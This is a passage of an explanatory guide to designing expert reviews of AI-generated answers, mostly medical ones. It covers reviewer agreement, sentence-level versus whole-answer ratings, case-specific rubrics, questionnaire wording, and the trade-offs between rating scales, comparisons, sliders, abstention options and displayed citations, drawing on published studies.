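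How well an answer communicated risks was hard to rate either way, because reviewers had to think of what the answer should have said. The question itself may be part of the problem. At the end of the study, the six physicians each rated six answers a second time. On whole answers, they repeated their own ratings for risks only 47% of the time. Two different physicians agreed about 49% of the time, based on a kappa of 0.24 with three options. Since physicians matched each other about as often as they matched themselves, they probably don't hold firm but conflicting opinions. The definition expected an answer to detail "all potential consequences", and few reviewers could say what a complete list would include.

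### How far to trust the comparison

The high agreement on correctness partly reflects how few errors the reviewers found. When rated by sentence, correctness averaged 0.99 out of 1 for the physicians' answers, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. If those averages are roughly pass rates, reviewers passed about 97% of what they rated. Two people who each passed 97% at random, without reading anything, would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A Randolph's kappa of 0.88 with two options also means 94% raw agreement, so an ordinary kappa, which accounts for how often reviewers use each label, would be close to zero.

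So the study doesn't show that reviewers are better at finding errors when they judge sentences. To test that, the researchers would have needed cases with planted errors.

Rating whole answers instead of single sentences did change what reviewers meant by correctness. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 when reviewers judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers judging whole answers favoured the longer, more elaborate ones from the AI models. Reviewers may also have marked the shorter answers down on correctness for what they left out, as in the fever example. Rating by sentence seems to keep correctness separate from other qualities, but it can miss errors that only appear when two sentences are read together, such as a dose in one and a frequency in another that together amount to too much of a drug.

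Merging the scale points adds some doubt, because the physicians used a five-point scale and the coefficients are based on three points. The six repeated answers add more doubt. On correctness, physicians repeated their own whole-answer ratings 97% of the time and their sentence ratings 86% of the time, even though different physicians agreed with each other more on sentences than on whole answers. Six answers are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from them.

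### Time and effort

Reviewers took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate its sentences. At those rates, a batch of twelve cases takes about 48 minutes with whole-answer ratings and 92 minutes with sentence ratings.

Bologna and colleagues propose judging only three sentences per answer, which would take about as long as judging the whole answer. Ratings based on three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with ratings based on all six. This is partly because the three sentences are among the six. Even if every sentence rating were random, the average of three would have a correlation of about √(3/6), or 0.71, with the average of six. The time saving is an estimate because nobody used a three-sentence form. Reviewers would still have to read the question and the whole answer, so halving the sentences probably wouldn't halve the time.

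Checking three sentences from each answer may be enough to compare the average correctness of two systems, but it isn't enough to find dangerous answers. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

After the study, the physicians filled in a workload survey based on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of questions about how demanding a task feels. They rated each item on a scale from 1 to 7.

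| Question | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Physical demand | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Feeling rushed | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| Effort | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Success at the task | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 1.50 |

The physicians found it easier to rate whole answers, but they felt more successful and less frustrated when they rated sentences. One preferred rating sentences despite the extra mental effort because the ratings had more depth. Another found the highlighted sentences tricky because they still had to be read in context. The difference in success totals two points across the six physicians, so one physician could account for all of it. The difference in frustration totals six points and is a little more convincing.

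An organiser cannot tell from these results which form more reviewers would finish, because the study did not measure attrition and its reviewers were freelancers paid by the hour. At the average speeds, each spent about 10 hours on whole answers and 19 on sentences. A doctor who volunteers for an evening might accept the whole-answer form but abandon the sentence form, even if the sentence form is more satisfying.

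Given this evidence, a mixed form seems best for most reviews. Reviewers can check correctness sentence by sentence where factual errors matter most, and judge relevance once for the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist to identify missing risks.

### Rubrics written for each case

A checklist for the fever question might have three criteria: the answer names the warning signs (weight 5), gives a safe dose of paracetamol (weight 3) and recommends drinks (weight 2). The score is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight. The fever answer meets the second and third, so it scores (3 + 2)/10, or 50%. If the checklist's author had weighted the warning signs at 1, the same answer would score 5/6, or 83%. The score therefore depends partly on weights the author chose before any reviewer read the answer.

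Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Twenty clinicians wrote the 1,646 rubrics in the final set, two for each of 823 cases. The study tested Hyperscribe, a system that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's record, so the clinicians judged notes instead of answers to questions.

For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, usually about five. A language model scored the two notes against the rubric three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

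Rubrics save the most clinician time when they are reused. The researchers tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on ten notes per case each, or about 57,600 notes. The model scored every note without another clinician having to read it. Repeated scores hardly varied, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

Writing the rubrics took 919 hours. The researchers divide that time by all 3,108 rubrics they accepted, which gives 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Dividing by only the 1,646 in the final set gives 33.5 minutes each, or about $56. A language model wrote rubrics for $0.02 each.

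Bologna's physicians spent four minutes on a whole answer. By a rough comparison, a rubric that takes 17.7 minutes to write saves clinicians' time from the fifth answer to the same case onwards, and one that takes 33.5 minutes saves time from the ninth. An organiser who wants to judge one answer per case, once, would spend more expert time writing rubrics than judging. If experts also do the scoring, the rubric may make their judgments more consistent, but it won't replace the time they spend.

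Rubrics don't remove disagreement between experts, either. The researchers ranked the ten notes for each case by each clinician's rubric and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the typical tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57. For the last three it was 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means the two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order. Even these figures may overstate how much the clinicians agreed, because every rubric had to include the same two criteria, one on completeness and one on not repeating information already in the record.

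Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to better notes, which were harder to rank because most scored near the maximum. For those last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.46. The researchers point out that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things. A model's rubric is therefore a useful first draft, but an expert needs to check whether it includes the warning signs.

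Clinicians had to create 5,797 rubrics to get about 3,100 that passed the acceptance test. When two notes were almost equally good, they had to find a criterion that separated them. In the companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), one clinician describes this as looking for "a distinction without a difference". Clinicians also found it hard to turn treatment plans and patients' emotions into criteria. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the work and employs some of the researchers. Nobody has yet repeated the work on another company's system.

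### Questions that ask two things

The fever form's original question was *double-barrelled*, meaning it asked for one answer to two or more questions. Such questions have been tested in surveys of other people, but not directly on professionals judging AI answers. In *Double Barreled Questions*, Menold (2020) ran two randomized experiments comparing double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one part. The results differed between versions, and at least one of the single questions was more valid than its double-barrelled version. People answered the double-barrelled questions as quickly as the single ones, and sometimes faster, which suggests that some of them answered only one part.

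In *Capturing Richer Information* (2020), participants answered by marking a range on a scale instead of a point. They marked wider ranges for questions that combined two activities, such as cooking and eating, than for questions about either one alone. An ordinary Likert item would hide that uncertainty because everyone has to choose a single number.

Splitting double-barrelled questions doesn't always help. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* compared a standard personality questionnaire with a simplified version among 2,234 people in the United States and Britain. The simplified version, which had no double-barrelled statements, was no more reliable, and its statements fitted the intended personality traits less well. For example, "Can be cold and uncaring" had become "Can be cold", which is vaguer.

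These results are compatible if the effect of a two-part question depends on how closely its parts are related. "Cold" and "uncaring" clarify each other. But an AI answer can easily be correct and incomplete, and a reviewer asked about both in one question has no good way to reply. An organiser can keep "clear and easy to follow" as one question but should split "correct and complete".

Question writers often miss problems in their own wording. *EmpathiSEr* (2025), a questionnaire on empathy in software engineering, originally had a statement about not adapting to users' "preferences, needs, or feedback". Such statements were split in response to comments from experts and from practitioners in trial interviews.

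### Agreeing, disagreeing and "not"

Likert items are popular because the same answer options fit any statement. The alternative is an *item-specific* question, whose options describe the quality being rated. For example, the reviewer answers "How easy is the answer to understand?" with options from "very hard" to "very easy", instead of rating "The answer is easy to understand" from disagree to agree.

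Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested both kinds of question in the European Social Survey, a series of interviews with the general public. One question was whether doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. The researchers estimated each version's quality, the share of the variation in responses that reflects the opinion being measured. The average quality across 14 countries was 0.74 when people chose how often doctors do this, 0.37 when they agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" do it, and 0.20 when the statement said "rarely".

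Reviewers can disagree with a statement for opposite reasons. If a reviewer disagrees that "the answer gives the right amount of detail", the organiser can't tell whether the reviewer thought it gave too much or too little. Offering the options "too little", "about right" and "too much" makes this clear.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which is called *acquiescence*. Saris and colleagues list politeness, deference to the researcher, and saving effort as explanations. A senior physician is unlikely to defer to the form's author, but may well start agreeing to save effort by the tenth case of the evening.

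Better answer options can't make up for missing knowledge. When the survey asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, the item-specific version had a quality of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the version that asked people whether they agreed that doctors "usually" do. The researchers think most people didn't know the answer. Doctors reviewing an AI answer have a similar problem if they must guess at the patient's kidney function, however well the question is worded.

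Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions* and found mixed results, but recommended item-specific questions for most purposes. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) argues instead that there is little evidence that replacing agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones improves the data. For a new form, item-specific questions are probably the better choice, since they require no extra work from reviewers and make a low score easier to interpret. An organiser who wants to compare results with an earlier study should keep that study's wording.

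Some questionnaires include *reversed items*, where agreeing means a bad score, to catch people who agree with everything. Careless negative wording can cause mistakes. For example, a reviewer who has noticed an omission must disagree with "The answer does not leave out anything important", and a tired reviewer may tick the wrong end of the scale. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which positive and negative versions of the same content agreed poorly to moderately, with intraclass correlation coefficients from 0.35 to 0.76.

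Questionnaire experts disagree on whether reversed items are ever worth using. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* allow a few to control acquiescence but warn against reversing an item by simply adding "not". In *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) examined 700 people's responses to a fatigue questionnaire and argue that reversing items is probably never a good remedy for biased responses. In a review of AI answers, a case with a planted error is a better test of attention because the reviewer has to read the answer to pass.

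### When to ask for written reasons

An organiser can learn what was wrong with the fever answer from the comment "no warning signs", but not from a score of 2. In the OMNI pilot, clinicians wrote 4,010 comments alongside their 9,600 ratings. For the pharmacy education questions, 73 comments were about content the clinicians had expected but didn't find. Someone improving the system could act on those comments more easily than on a low average rating.

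The clinicians were told to justify their ratings briefly, but left about four comments for every ten ratings. They were also investigators with a stake in the study, so outside reviewers would probably write less. If the form required a reason for every rating, some reviewers might type a few meaningless words or quit.

Asking reviewers for reasons is most useful in a small trial before the main review, while the organiser can still change the questions. In two pilot rounds, Bologna and colleagues had candidate reviewers explain their answers when they disagreed strongly with others. With the fever form, the organiser could have learned from one round of reasons that three doctors were each answering a different question.

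In the main review, the organiser can ask for reasons only for the ratings that matter most, such as any judgment that an answer could cause harm. But a reviewer in a hurry may then learn that "no harm" is the quicker choice. To reduce the difference in effort, the organiser can let reviewers click on the dangerous sentence, or choose "something is missing" and add a few words. The organiser can also ask for a reason after a few randomly chosen favourable ratings, so that approving an answer doesn't always save time.

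## Choosing a rating scale or a comparison

Suppose the organiser wants Dr Osei to judge whether an AI answer is complete. She could tick yes or no, choose a point on a five-point scale, type a number from 0 to 100, or move a slider. If she sees several answers to the same question, she could instead pick the more complete of two, or the most and least complete of four. These formats produce different information, and some take her far longer than others.

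### Judging one answer at a time

A yes/no criterion works well for a fault that should disqualify an answer, such as leaving out the warning signs of a serious fever. The organiser learns what share of the answers pass, but not how badly the others fail. In the German exam study, Philipp and colleagues told physicians to mark an answer "incorrect" if it contained an error, left out something necessary, was too vague or could be unsafe. A count of incorrect answers therefore mixes harmless vagueness with dangerous advice. The hardest part for reviewers is deciding whether a borderline answer passes.

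A Likert item, or any question with a few ordered steps, also records how good or bad an answer is, but the reviewer has to remember what a 4 means and apply the same standard from the first case to the twelfth. The average can mislead, since an average of 3 may mean that everyone chose 3 or that half the panel chose 1 and half chose 5. Averaging also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which reviewers may not intend.

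Rating scales are the usual choice. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-written text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales. It also cites a finding that scores for different qualities become less correlated when people judge each quality in a separate task. An organiser who worries that good prose is raising the scores for correctness could separate the tasks this way, but reviewers would have to read every answer once for each quality.

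A numeric scale such as 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions than a scale with fewer points, but this is useful only if reviewers can make them. Dr Osei can give one answer 62 and another 65, but she may be unable to explain the difference or to repeat it next week.

### Judging answers against each other

In a *paired comparison*, the reviewer sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. She doesn't need a fixed standard because she judges the answers against each other. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this argument for conversations with chatbots. Two researchers compared pairs of conversations, with "cannot tell" as a third option, and agreed with a kappa of 0.83.

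*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested pairwise comparisons against ratings, using computer-generated gestures. The intraclass correlation was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, and people finished each page about six seconds faster with comparisons. But a gesture takes moments to watch, while a doctor comparing two long answers has to read both and keep both in mind.

A comparison also counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, and it can't show whether either answer is good enough. If two answers to the mother of the feverish child both omit the warning signs, one of them still wins. An organiser who uses comparisons to choose a system for patients should therefore add a yes/no question about harm for each answer.

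*Best-worst scaling* extends the comparison to a small set, usually of four. If the reviewer picks A as the best and D as the worst, the organiser knows that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Two choices have settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. An answer's score is

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

In best-worst scaling, an answer that appears in seven sets of four and is chosen as best in three and worst in one scores (3 − 1)/7, or about 0.29. Like pairwise comparison, this method only ranks the answers, so the top one may still be dangerous. Reviewers also have to choose a best and a worst even when all four answers are nearly the same.

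### The count for eight answers

A reviewer who rates n answers to one question makes n judgments per criterion, while one who compares every pair makes n(n − 1)/2. Two answers need two ratings or one comparison, so comparing them takes fewer judgments when the organiser only wants to choose between two systems. Eight answers need eight ratings or 28 comparisons.

Researchers at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, arranged eight texts into 14 blocks of four for best-worst scaling. With 14 blocks, each text can appear seven times and share a block with each other text three times.

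| Format, for one criterion | Screens | Choices | Texts to read, with repeats | Pairs settled, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 8 | 8 | 8 | none directly |
| All pairs | 28 | 28 | 56 | 28 |
| Blocks of four | 14 | 28 | 56 | 70 |

The blocks halve the number of screens, but reviewers make as many choices and see as many texts as they do with pairs. The same work settles 70 pairs instead of 28. Reviewers will remember some of what they have read, so the seventh look at a text should take less time than the first.

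The saving over ratings also depends on how long the texts are. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), Kiritchenko and Mohammad studied how positive or negative people find individual terms, and found that three best-worst judgments per term were as reliable as ten ratings. But each best-worst judgment covers four terms, so people read 12 terms for every 10 they would read when rating. This hardly matters when a term is a word or two. With AI answers of 200 words, reading takes most of the time, and best-worst scaling could easily be slower.

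An organiser can sometimes use fewer blocks per person than the Fraunhofer researchers did. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) cites evidence that about two blocks per item give reliable scores, or 16 blocks for eight answers. Several reviewers can split these blocks, although the scores then depend partly on who received which block.

### Four methods on the same texts

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer (2025) tested what difference the format makes. Twenty people evaluated the same eight texts, with five people using each of four methods. Four language models had written the texts to answer one question about why a company conducts listening tests. The participants had passed an English test but were not experts judging answers in their own field.

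| Method | Average time | Choices per person | Seconds per choice | People needed to compare eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 26 minutes | 80 | 20 | 13 |
| Yes/no criteria | 33 minutes | 80 | 24 | 160 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | 56 | 41 | 153 |
| Pairs | 61 minutes | 280 | 13 | 187 |

People made each choice between two texts quickly, but they had to make 280 choices because they compared 28 pairs on ten qualities. Best-worst scaling looks faster than it is because the people who used it judged only two qualities, honesty and comprehensibility, while the other groups judged all ten. At the same speed, judging all ten with best-worst scaling would have taken more than three hours.

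The last column shows how many people the researchers estimate each method needs to detect differences between the texts. At €12 an hour, the ratings would cost about €69 in total, compared with €1,044 to €2,297 for the other methods. Ratings probably need fewer people than yes/no criteria, because a score from 1 to 5 carries more information than a yes or no. But the estimates depend on effect sizes measured with only five people per method, so they are too imprecise for planning a panel.

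Popp and colleagues also checked validity. They used a computer measure to rank the texts by how close each was in meaning to a reference answer, then compared this ranking with the people's rankings. Kendall's tau was between 0.55 and 0.64 for the four methods, and they concluded that all four gave valid results.

The test was too easy to support a strong conclusion. The researchers had deliberately included each model's worst text, and three of these were nonsense, including one that was little more than the letters A to E. Anyone who placed the five readable texts above the three nonsensical ones, and ordered the rest at random, would average a tau of 15/28, or 0.54. According to the published scores, ratings, yes/no criteria and paired comparisons each matched the computer's order on five of the ten pairs of readable texts and reversed it on the other five. Best-worst scaling matched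 it on six. The computer's order is also a poor guide to quality, since a text can be close in meaning to the reference answer and still be hard to read.

GPT-4 came first by every method, largely because its worst text was still readable. Llama came second with ratings and yes/no criteria, but Luminous came second with pairwise comparisons. Different people used each method, so the format may not explain the change in order.

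The participants' complaints are more useful to an organiser. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted options such as "partly true". People who used best-worst scaling complained more about having to choose a best and a worst than about repetition. Scrolling frustrated all five who gave ratings, but that is a fault of the page rather than the format. The researchers supervised everyone in an office, so the study can't show how many would have quit at home.

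### How many steps a scale needs

Most of the evidence on the number of steps in a rating scale comes from surveys of the public and of patients. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes a study of about 2,000 former hospital patients in Switzerland, in which a health questionnaire was more reliable with five steps than with two or three. Patients also found the five-step version more acceptable.

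Each step added to a rating scale helps less than the one before. Roster, Lucianetti and Albaum (2015), in *Exploring Slider vs. Categorical Response Formats in Web-Based Surveys*, conclude from earlier research that reliability and validity improve little beyond about seven steps. One of the studies they cite, *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, used simulated responses to 30 related questions. A reviewer of AI answers usually answers one question per quality, so the result may not apply exactly. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, warns that practical rules are often hard to draw from this research. Five to seven steps is a reasonable choice, but no strong evidence favors five over seven.

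### Does a wider range help?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment that does not directly address this choice. Twelve graduate students each scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six collections, which included AI answers, summaries and pairs of sentences. The table gives the intraclass correlation for the average of all twelve students' scores.

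| What the students scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
| Toxic language | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Answers to general requests | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

These figures are high because they describe a panel of twelve students. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the figures in the first row to about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. For answers to general requests, which most resemble the cases in an expert review, a single student's reliability would be about 0.43 on the 0–5 scale and 0.34 on the 0–100 scale.

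The differences between scales are small and inconsistent. The 0–100 scale had the lowest agreement for both kinds of answers but the highest for summaries. The lower overall figure for 0–10 came mainly from the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836. The six women's agreement barely changed, at 0.933 and 0.932. With so few people, one or two who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused the drop.

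Students could give fractional scores, such as 3.5, on every scale, so the 0–5 scale had far more than six possible scores. The experiment therefore compared numeric ranges and can't show whether a scale with six fixed steps works better than one with eleven.

Each student also scored every item three times, once per scale. Li and colleagues shuffled the items and left about a week or more between sessions, but a student who remembered an item could have converted the earlier score to the new scale. That would make the scales look more alike than they are.

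The paper's main finding is about agreement between people and models. The students' average scores matched those of six language models most closely on the 0–5 scale, with a correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. This is useful to someone who wants a model to reproduce a panel's scores, but it doesn't show that people judge better on a 0–5 scale.

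### Labels and the middle step

If only the ends of a scale have labels, each reviewer has to decide what a 2 or a 4 means. Labels such as "slightly" and "moderately" reduce the guesswork, although reviewers may still read them differently. People also seem to like worded labels. Roster and colleagues describe experiments by Derham on banking surveys, in which people preferred buttons with worded labels to movable smiley faces, and the faces to buttons with numbers alone.

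Labels may also reduce the use of the middle step. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues redesigned the Fraunhofer rating page and labelled all five steps. The number of 3s fell from 59 to 33, but they also changed much else and tested five new people.

Whether to include a middle step depends on the question. If the options run from "too little detail" to "too much", the scale needs one because the middle is the best score. A question about harm runs from none to severe and has no neutral point. On a scale from disagree to agree, leaving out the middle step, as OMNI does with its four-step scale, makes reviewers take a side. This gives the organiser a clearer result but records some balanced opinions as weak approval or disapproval.

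### Sliders or buttons

A slider is a way of entering a score, and the scale behind it can have seven steps or a hundred. Designers often choose sliders to make a survey more engaging, but most of the evidence, which comes from web surveys, favours buttons.

Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011), in *Sliders for the Smart*, randomly assigned 779 people to rate two ideas for health products with either a seven-step slider or a row of seven buttons. Of the 391 people with sliders, 20 left the survey at that point, compared with three of the 388 with buttons. The two ratings took an average of 35 seconds with sliders and 16 with buttons. At that rate, sliders would add nearly eight minutes to the 48 ratings in Dr Osei's batch. The researchers ran the survey in 2001 with sliders built in Java, which may have loaded slowly, so a modern slider should take less time.

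Highly educated reviewers may be less likely to give up. Among people with roughly a college degree or more, four of 165 quit with sliders and one of 156 with buttons. The researchers found no difference between the two formats in this group, but with only five departures, their test was unlikely to detect one. Sliders slowed people down at every level of education.

Sliders also make missing answers hard to recognise. In this experiment, the handle started in the middle, and the survey recorded a middle rating for anyone who didn't move it, so an organiser couldn't tell a skipped question from a considered middle rating. Even so, people with sliders had fewer middle ratings, 11% against 16% for one product and 12% against 21% for the other. They may have thought they had to move the handle. Starting the handle elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. Roster and colleagues cite an experiment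 in which sliders produced higher scores than buttons whether the handle started at the top or the bottom.

Later work suggests that dragging is the problem. Funke (2016), in *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales*, compared sliders with buttons and with *visual analogue scales*, which are lines that people click on. Sliders took longer and lowered the response rate, especially on mobile devices, while the lines and buttons had neither drawback. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* also found more missing answers with sliders than with buttons, but no significant change in the number of "not applicable" answers. Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud, in *Are sliders too slick for surveys?*, found more weaknesses than strengths in sliders on mobile devices.

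The clearest exception is a study of professionals, in which Roster and colleagues tested sliders and buttons on business managers in Italy and found no significant difference in their responses. They also cite a Dutch study in which people enjoyed dragging sliders the first time but found it less pleasant and less interesting in a second survey. A reviewer who has to drag 48 sliders in one evening will probably lose interest sooner.

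An organiser who wants fine-grained scores can use a line that reviewers click on. Funke and Reips (2012), in *Why Semantic Differentials in Web-Based Research*, compared 250-position lines with five-point scales. People using the lines corrected their ratings more often and were no more likely to drop out. Buttons are simpler if five or seven steps are enough.

### When a reviewer has no score to give

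If the form offers only the numbers from 1 to 5, reviewers may tick 3 for different reasons. When asked whether the warfarin answer is complete, Dr Brandt may tick 3 as a neutral opinion, because the answer covers the main points but misses some useful ones. Dr Lin, the paediatrician, rarely sees patients on warfarin and can't judge, but may also tick 3. A reviewer asked to rate the quality of the references in an answer that has none may do the same because the question is not applicable.

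These 3s distort the average. If two doctors who know the drug score the answer 2, and three who don't know it choose 3, the average is 2.6 instead of the informed doctors' 2. The panel also appears to agree quite closely, although most of its members had no opinion. The form needs a middle step for balanced opinions, where the question has a middle, and separate buttons for "not applicable" and "I cannot judge this". The average should include the middle step but leave out responses from the two buttons.

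MedQADE, the full set of exam questions that Philipp and colleagues published in July 2026, gives an idea of how often physicians can't judge an AI answer. It contains 3,800 questions with five AI answers each, and physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. The guidelines stated that abstaining did not reflect the answer's quality.

The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Part of this rise may be because the physicians rated the difficulty themselves, and a doctor who can't judge an answer will probably call the question hard. Still, without the option to abstain, physicians would have guessed in many of these cases, and their guesses would have looked the same as expert opinions.

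Physicians varied widely in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, the middle half of them abstained between 7% and 41% of the time. Some may have known less about the topics, while others may have wanted more certainty before giving a verdict. The guidelines should therefore specify how sure a reviewer needs to be, for example sure enough to give a colleague the same verdict without looking it up.

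Abstentions also leave fewer judgments per answer. Most MedQADE questions initially went to two physicians. If one abstained, the other's verdict alone became the consensus. An organiser who wants two opinions on every answer needs a spare reviewer for these cases.

The MedQADE option covered only a lack of expertise. Dr Osei has a different problem when she knows the drug but not how well the patient's kidneys work. A form can ask anyone who clicks "I cannot judge this" to choose between "outside my field" and "the case lacks information". The organiser can then send the case to another specialist or add the missing details. The organiser can also check whether reviewers click the button more often towards the end of a batch, since tired reviewers may use it to skip difficult cases.

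### Matching the format to the purpose

Many reviews have more than one purpose, and the organiser can combine formats on the same page as long as reviewers don't have to relearn the form for each case.

| Purpose | Format | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Find dangerous answers | A yes/no question for each serious fault | "I cannot judge this", with a reason |
| Measure how good a system's answers are | Five to seven labelled steps, with buttons | "Not applicable" where a question may not fit |
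| Choose between two systems | Pairs of answers to the same question | "No real difference", and a yes/no question on harm for each answer |
| Rank several systems with long answers | A rating of each answer | Pairs for the systems that finish close together |
| Rank many short texts | Best-worst scaling in blocks of four | A minimum standard that the winner must also meet |
| Record fine differences in quality | A line that reviewers click on, or a typed number | Example answers at several points on the scale |
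| Compare results with an earlier study | The earlier study's format | The same labels and the same number of steps |

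## Deciding which sources and reference answers to show

Besides the question and the AI's answer, Dr Osei's page for the warfarin case could show the answer's citations, the text of the cited passages, background on the patient, and a reference answer. Each helps her catch a different kind of error, but also takes time to read and may sway her judgment.

| What the page shows | Error it can reveal | What reading it adds | How it may sway the reviewer |
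|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own citations | A source that doesn't exist or doesn't suit the question | Seconds, if she only looks at the titles | The answer seems better supported than it is |
| The cited passages | A claim that its source doesn't support | Anything from a sentence to several pages per source | She checks the claims that have passages and overlooks what is missing |
| Background on the case | Advice that is wrong for this patient | Seconds for three lines, about ten minutes for a hospital record | She blames the AI for missing facts it never had |
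| A reference answer | An omission | A second answer to read for every case | She treats every difference as a fault |

The organiser can decide what to show reviewers by looking at the questions on the review form. A question about omissions needs a reference answer or a list of required points, while a question about clarity needs no sources or reference material.

### Citations that mostly go unchecked

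Citations can make people trust an answer even if they never look at the sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 303 members of the public. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some people saw links that a web search had found for the answer, and others saw links found for other people's questions. The researchers added the links after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the citations couldn't have improved the text.

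Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. Of the 197 participants who saw links, 83 checked at least once. When people checked random links, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Checking may have removed the trust that random links added, but the people who checked may also have been more suspicious from the start.

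The same weakness appears in a much larger set of votes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on a public website. Visitors asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web, and picked the better one. For about 800 conversations, a language model then checked each claim against its cited web page and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

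Users favoured answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and liked irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The coefficients are in log odds. If the data were normalised in the usual way, an answer with one standard deviation more of either supporting or irrelevant citations would have about a 57% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal answer.

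These are correlations, and length may explain some of the effect. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, and the researchers appear to have estimated the effect of length separately. The "irrelevant" category also included some subtle cases, such as a source on a related topic or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, so a user could have opened the link and still missed the problem.

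### Researchers who could open the sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among experts. They analysed 12,249 comparisons between AI answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who could open the cited papers. They measured the number of citations and also their variety, using Shannon entropy:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

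where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each has twice as many citations, but its variety is only about 1.55.

An answer one standard deviation ahead in variety was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one that far ahead in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. When variety stays the same, extra citations in an answer mostly repeat sources it already cites, so the researchers may have disliked repetition. Dislike of repetition can't be the whole explanation, because an answer one standard deviation ahead on both measures would still be about 1.7 points less likely to win.

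In a second set of 169 comparisons, made by 31 PhD-level judges, the effects had the same directions but were larger, at +11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number. These judges also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1 points). With so few comparisons, the directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that experts are better than the public at recognizing padding. Search Arena's users judged answers to their own questions, most of which asked for more than a simple fact, and only they knew exactly what they wanted. When three experts judged 100 of those comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, excluding ties.

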